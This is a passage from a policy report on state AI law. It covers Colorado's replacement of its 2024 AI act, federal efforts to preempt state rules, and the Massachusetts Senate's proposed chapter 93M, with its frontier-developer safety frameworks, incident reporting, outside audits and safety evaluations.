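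The act required the most of deployers, which had to run a risk-management program and complete an impact assessment of each high-risk system, repeating it every year and after any substantial change. Each assessment had to cover the system's purpose, its data and outputs, the risk of discrimination, the steps taken to reduce that risk, and the plan for monitoring the system in use. A deployer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general. The act also gave individuals rights to notice, an explanation, correction of their data and an appeal. A company that met the requirements gained a legal presumption that it had used reasonable care.

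The act never took effect. Polis had doubts about it from the start and urged lawmakers to revise it, and in August 2025 they delayed its effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Simpson notes in *xAI v. Bonta* that Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on April 9, 2026, to block enforcement on constitutional grounds. Following a December 2025 executive order that targeted state AI laws, the US Justice Department joined the case against the state, and enforcement stopped that same month. On May 14 Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed the act and replaced it with a narrower one. The lawsuit may have hastened the rewrite, but lawmakers had been looking for a way to change the act for two years.

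### The replacement

The new law applies to automated decision-making technology, which processes personal data and produces an output that makes, guides or assists a decision about an individual. Its duties apply when that output "materially influences" a consequential decision. From January 1, 2027, deployers will have five main duties, according to 葉:

- **Notice:** tell people clearly, before the decision, that they are using the technology.
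- **Explanation:** within 30 days of an adverse outcome, explain the decision and the technology's role in plain language.
- **Correction:** let people correct inaccurate personal data used in the decision.
- **Human review:** offer a "meaningful" review by a person and a chance at reconsideration.
- **Records:** keep records of their compliance.

Developers must tell deployers a system's purpose, its known limits and the categories of data used to train it. If a system leads to discrimination that violates Colorado's existing civil rights law, the developer and deployer share liability according to fault. Individuals cannot sue under the new law itself. The attorney general enforces it, and until 2030 companies have 60 days to fix a violation unless it was knowing or repeated. Industry groups asked California for a similar grace period in SB 53 but did not get one.

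Weiser's office proposed rules in August, revised them on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. One of the main questions is how much influence counts as material. In its cover letter, the office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. No court appears to have delayed the new law, and on November 20 *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave January 1 as the compliance date.

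### One rejected loan

Suppose an online lender in Colorado uses an AI system to score applicants and rejects a woman because her score is too low. Lending is a consequential decision under both laws.

Under the 2024 act, the lender's obligations would have begun before she applied. Its impact assessment would have had to examine whether the system put older or Black applicants, for example, at an unlawful disadvantage, and what the lender had done about it. After rejecting her, the lender would have had to give her the main reasons, a chance to correct her data and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a person. If the system turned out to discriminate, the attorney general could have acted against the lender for failing to use reasonable care, even if the applicant had never complained.

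Under the new law she still gets notice, an explanation within 30 days, and the chance to correct her data and ask for human review. If the system misread her income, these rights may be enough to get her the loan. If it systematically underrates people like her, she will have trouble finding out, because her file contains nothing about other applicants and the lender no longer has to produce an impact assessment. Discrimination in lending remains illegal under other laws, but someone has to detect it before those laws can be enforced.

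SB 53 would not apply to this decision, even if the lender had built its system on a frontier model. The lender did not train that model, and the harm from a wrongly rejected loan is far below the law's thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

### Cost, patchwork and lost protection

Businesses object to the cost of these laws and to the differences between them. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of compliance. It complained that the state had published no estimate of what the rules would cost, and that a promise of lenient enforcement would not bind the attorney general later. Technology and banking groups made similar requests, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance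 Window*. The complaint about timing is strong, because a company can't easily design a human review process around rules still in draft two months before they apply. The broader claim about cost is hard to judge without an estimate.

AI companies also face different rules in different states. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also take effect on January 1, 2027, and Zweifel-Keegan describes their thresholds as "vastly different" from Colorado's, so a lender operating in both states will have to work out separately which of its systems each state covers. Frontier developers face different reporting deadlines in California and New York and an audit requirement in Illinois. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's two auditing laws, arguing that they add to this fragmentation. Anthropic told California lawmakers that it would prefer a federal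 standard, but it backed SB 53 because it did not expect the development of powerful AI to pause until the federal government acted.

In October, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked Colorado for stronger rules. The case against the rewrite is that it removed the duties meant to prevent bad decisions and kept the rights people can use after one. Those rights depend on each person noticing a problem, having time to pursue it and recognizing a pattern from a single case. An impact assessment could have found the pattern across thousands of applicants. Nobody knows how well the assessments would have worked, because no company ever had to complete one under the act. The final rules could weaken the remaining rights further if they define material influence narrowly. A lender might then argue that its AI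 score merely informed a loan officer and that the applicant has no right to a review.

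## Massachusetts between promotion and regulation

Massachusetts has no law like California's SB 53. In July 2026, its Senate passed a bill that includes similar rules and would authorize another $75 million for AI, but the House has not agreed to it. State lawmakers worked on these rules while the White House and some members of Congress were trying to stop states from regulating AI.

### Federal attempts to block state laws

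In mid-2025 congressional Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's main budget bill. Supporters argued that the ban would prevent a patchwork of state laws and help US companies compete with China, according to Athol Daily News' *Implementation, not regulation, of ‘transformational’ AI on Healey’s radar* (2025). The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In *Massachusetts Legislators Announce Opposition to AI Regulation Moratorium Order* (2025), the Office of Senator Michael Moore credited Massachusetts Senator Ed Markey with leading the effort to remove it. A second attempt to pass a ban, through the annual defense bill, also failed.

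In December 2025 Trump turned to an executive order. A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so this one relies on lawsuits and federal funding. As Moore's office described it, the order directs the US attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI rules in court. It also tells federal agencies to identify "burdensome" state rules and withhold funds, such as money for rural broadband, from states that keep them. In March 2026 the White House followed with a legislative framework for Congress, and that spring the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado.

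Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Westford, Massachusetts, wrote the next major proposal with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would freeze state regulation of AI development for three years. According to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, federal law would govern how companies develop models, while states would keep their authority over how people use and deploy AI. Under that division, Colorado's law on automated decisions would probably survive, but the freeze would probably cover SB 53 and the Massachusetts Senate's rules because both bind developers.

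On June 16, 2026, more than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption from the draft. A day later, Common Cause Massachusetts, the Disability Law Center and local chapters of the progressive group Indivisible urged Trahan to reconsider. They argued that regulators were already falling behind, and cited Massachusetts research into chatbots that give questionable medical advice and tools that show alarming content to minors.

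Trahan replied that her plan reshapes state power without taking it away, and that states could still act against discrimination, deception and harm to consumers. This reasonably answers the groups' examples, which mostly concern how AI products affect their users. However, development is hard to separate from use. A chatbot may give bad medical advice because of how one company trained it, how another deployed it, or both.

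Congress does not appear to have passed any version of preemption by early December 2026. *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026) reported that there was still no formal federal framework for AI safeguards in October. Axios had predicted that if Democrats retook the House, their framework would probably replace Trahan's bipartisan draft and concede less on preemption. The Democrats' victory in the November midterms makes that more likely. The current Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any unfinished bill.

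### The governor and the legislature respond

In June 2025, while Congress was still considering the ten-year ban, reporters asked Healey whether the federal government should be able to stop states from regulating AI. She said she hadn't focused much on that. When they pressed her, she described herself as "less focused on regulation and more focused on implementation" and pointed to the Hub.

On its own, that quotation makes her sound more opposed to regulation than she was. In the same exchange, she acknowledged that AI needed some guardrails, said she was glad Congress would look at them, and added that this did not prevent states from acting.

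State legislators took a firmer position in December 2025. Five senators and eight representatives from the joint committee that handles AI wrote to Healey, to the state attorney general and to the state's members of Congress, including Trahan. They asked for "all legislative and legal measures possible" against Trump's order, which they considered a violation of the separation of powers. The committee's chairs, Moore and Representative Tricia Farley-Bouvier, led the effort. The legislature was then considering bills on AI in health insurance decisions, employee evaluations and election disinformation.

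Farley-Bouvier argued that promoting AI and setting guardrails "go hand in hand". She said the state had invested more than $100 million in AI development, but it had only authorized borrowing for most of that sum and had not yet borrowed it.

By September 2026 Healey was speaking more about regulation. She called for federal guardrails on AI, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *AI advancements leave governors on edge* (2026). She had already welcomed the idea of Congress setting rules, so this was more a change of emphasis than a reversal.

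That month she also restricted data center construction by executive order. AI experts told the Boston broadcaster GBH that the order "makes sense" (Adame 2026, *AI experts say Healey’s order restricting data center construction in Mass*). One thought it was too early to tell whether the order would conflict with her plan to make Massachusetts an AI hub.

Any conflict is more likely to come later than now. The Hub's machines are in an existing data center, so limits on new construction would not stop them from running. But later systems at Holyoke will need more power and cooling, and startups that outgrow their share of the Hub's computing may want new facilities nearby. The order responds to the real strain that data center construction is putting on energy supplies in Massachusetts and other states. Moore had proposed a data center moratorium in July as an amendment to the Senate's economic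 development bill, but the Massachusetts Legislature's list of amendments (2026) records it as withdrawn.

### From S.37 to the economic development bill

State Senator Barry Finegold, who signed the December letter, had already proposed rules for frontier developers. His first bill, S.37, resembled SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. According to his summary on the Legislature's page for *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety*, developers of the riskiest models would have needed a way to shut them down completely and could not have released a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who used the clusters to train models. The bill also included a trust fund to support the Hub.

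In October 2025 the joint committee replaced S.37 with S.2630, which closely follows California's SB 53. The committee's text was filed on October 8, nine days after Newsom signed SB 53. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025) keeps the trust fund but has no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing risky models. It uses California's computing and revenue thresholds and its maximum penalty of $1 million. It also includes a plan for "MassCompute", a public cloud much like CalCompute.

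On July 16, 2026, the Senate Ways and Means Committee put a revised version of the rules into its economic development bill, S.3178, as a proposed chapter 93M of the state's General Laws. The chapter left out MassCompute. On outside audits, the committee proposed only a commission to study them, with a report due by March 1, 2027. A week later senators adopted Senator Michael Rush's amendment 471, which deleted the commission and made audits compulsory. They passed the bill just after midnight on July 24, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

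### What chapter 93M would require

The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3178* (2026) uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53, so the chapter would cover the same companies. Neither threshold depends on where a company is based.

The threshold for catastrophic risk is again 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

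As in California, each large developer would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework would have to explain how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, reduces the danger, protects the model's weights from theft and responds to incidents. It would also have to cover the company's assessment of whether its models can automate AI research, a subject missing from S.2630. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, the company would send the attorney general a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

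Developers would report critical safety incidents to the attorney general, or in an emergency to a suitable authority such as the police. The deadlines match California's, but more incidents would have to be reported. Theft or accidental release of a model's weights would qualify even if nobody was hurt, and so would a loss of control that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The second change could have mattered for the attack on Hugging Face, which a California official judged too minor for a report under SB 53. The Massachusetts text doesn't require an injury, so the attack would have been more likely to qualify, though OpenAI could still have argued that it did not show a greater catastrophic risk.

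Only the attorney general could seek penalties, up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The chapter sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers, but safety staff at both large and smaller developers could sue over retaliation for reporting a danger. A developer could meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the attorney general had approved as at least equivalent. This would reduce duplicate reporting if Congress or a federal agency adopted such a rule.

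### Risk reports and outside checks

Amendment 471 adds three recurring checks on large developers. The table follows the text in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026).

| Check | Done by | Frequency | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk report | The developer | At least every 180 days | The danger that remains after safeguards |
| Compliance audit | An outside auditor | Every year | Whether the developer met its framework and disclosure duties |
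| Safety evaluation | An outside evaluator | At least every 120 days | The models' dangers, and whether the evaluator agrees with the risk report |

Illinois already requires an annual audit, so the safety evaluation is the bigger change. An auditor could approve a company that had faithfully followed a weak framework, since the company writes its own. An evaluator would test the company's conclusions about its models and publish any disagreement. A developer would also need an evaluation within 30 days of each risk report, or three or four a year, depending on how often it published reports.

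The checks would also apply to some models that the public cannot use. Risk reports must cover a model used only internally if it is materially more capable than anything the company has released, and evaluators must have access to the company's most capable models.

The evaluators' independence is less secure. They must not depend financially on the developer or be paid according to their findings, and they must disclose their other work for the developer. But the developer chooses them and pays them unless the state arranges other funding, so an evaluator who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The attorney general would set standards for evaluators and could publish ratings of them, which would give them a reputation to protect. Pooled funding would protect their independence better, but it depends on a later appropriation.

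The attorney general could not stop a company from developing or releasing a model after a bad evaluation, as PYMNTS noted in *Anthropic and OpenAI Split as Massachusetts Pushes Nation’s Toughest AI Safety Rules* (2026), citing Bloomberg. The penalty clause covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the framework, but it does not mention audits or evaluations. To penalize a developer for skipping an evaluation, the attorney general would probably have to rely on its failure to publish the results.

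The amendment's dates also conflict. Chapter 93M would take effect on July 1, 2027, but its audits and evaluations would become mandatory on January 1, 2027, six months earlier.

### The same bill's money

Healey filed the original version of the bill, the Mass Wins Act, in April 2026. The administration's summary, *An Act Relative to Massachusetts Winning Global Investment, Talent, and Innovation* (Massachusetts Executive Office of Economic Development, 2026), lists spending on AI but no rules for AI companies.

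| | Healey's proposal | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $305 million | $561 million | $575.4 million |
| For AI | $75 million, including quantum | $75 million | $75 million |
| Frontier-AI rules | None in the summary | None | Chapter 93M, with outside audits and evaluations |

The two chambers added money for many other purposes but did not change Healey's figure for AI. The House started with a $425.1 million committee version, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *House readies $425M economic bill, minus Healey's centerpiece proposal* (2026). It passed a larger package 148 to 2, according to the newspaper's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, July 6-10* (2026).

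The $75 million is a bond authorization, like the Hub's original funding. The Senate committee's bill would cancel some older authorizations but not the $103 million from 2024, so the total authorized would rise to about $178 million. However, the Hub might not control the new money, because the state's economic development office would run the grants and could choose MassTech or one of three other agencies to administer them. Private businesses could apply, and the money would remain available until June 2036.

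Other parts of the Senate's bill also combine promotion with regulation. In *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026), the Massachusetts Senate announced $25 million for robotics research, a ban on most armed robots, and new criminal penalties for AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Finegold said of safety and competitiveness, "We can do both".

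### Who supports the rules

Mahoney (2026) wrote *Competitiveness Priorities for An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth* on behalf of the Massachusetts High Technology Council, a business group. She asked legislators to keep the $75 million and to drop or substantially revise the testing and audit requirements. She warned that state-specific rules would make Massachusetts less attractive for research and model development. She also asked for standards that match federal and other states' rules, protection for trade secrets, and time for companies acting in good faith to fix violations.

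Her concern about duplication is well founded, because large developers already face different requirements in California, New York and Illinois. Her concern about location is weaker, because a company based elsewhere could also be a large frontier developer under chapter 93M. Moving its laboratory out of Boston would not by itself remove its duties. A startup would also be exempt from the audits and evaluations until its revenue passed $500 million.

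PYMNTS reported in August that Anthropic and OpenAI were divided over the proposal. At an Axios event in Boston on September 29, Anthropic's Brian Peters defended the company's endorsement, arguing that AI companies "should not be grading their own homework". He also said the government needed the power to step in when an evaluator found a problem, a power that goes further than the bill's penalties. Anthropic would be subject to the rules and has spent money to influence the debate, sponsoring the event where Peters spoke and paying for a MassINC poll in July 2026.

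At the same event, Finegold said that states should not have to pursue AI legislation but would continue "until there's a federal law in place". He and Healey would both prefer Congress to set the rules, so their positions are closer than the history of the bill might suggest. They have differed mainly over what the state should do in the meantime.

### Still in conference

On July 30 the House rejected the Senate's text, and the chambers appointed a conference committee of six legislators to negotiate a single version. The Massachusetts Legislature's page for *An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth* (2026) lists Finegold, the original sponsor of the rules, among the committee's three senators.

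The bill was still in conference on December 3, according to Mendelsohn (2026) in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. New legislative rules let both chambers hold formal sessions on conference bills after July 31, the traditional deadline, as Healy (2026) explained in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*. But any bill that has not reached Governor Healey by the end of the term on January 5, 2027, will expire. In November, the House majority leader, Michael Moran, doubted that lawmakers would finish all 13 outstanding bills, as Lisinski (2026) reported in *Lower your expectations*. Twelve remained on December 3. Aaron Michlewitz, a House negotiator on the economic development bill, said some might fail, while his Senate counterpart, Michael Rodrigues, was optimistic.

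The AI rules could fail for reasons unrelated to AI. The negotiators also have to settle zoning and a disputed change to a tax rebate law that voters had approved. If they can't agree on the whole bill, the $75 million would expire too. They could also reach a deal by keeping the money, which both chambers support, and dropping chapter 93M. The House passed its version more than two weeks before the Senate adopted the AI rules, so House members have not yet voted on the audits and evaluations in amendment 471.
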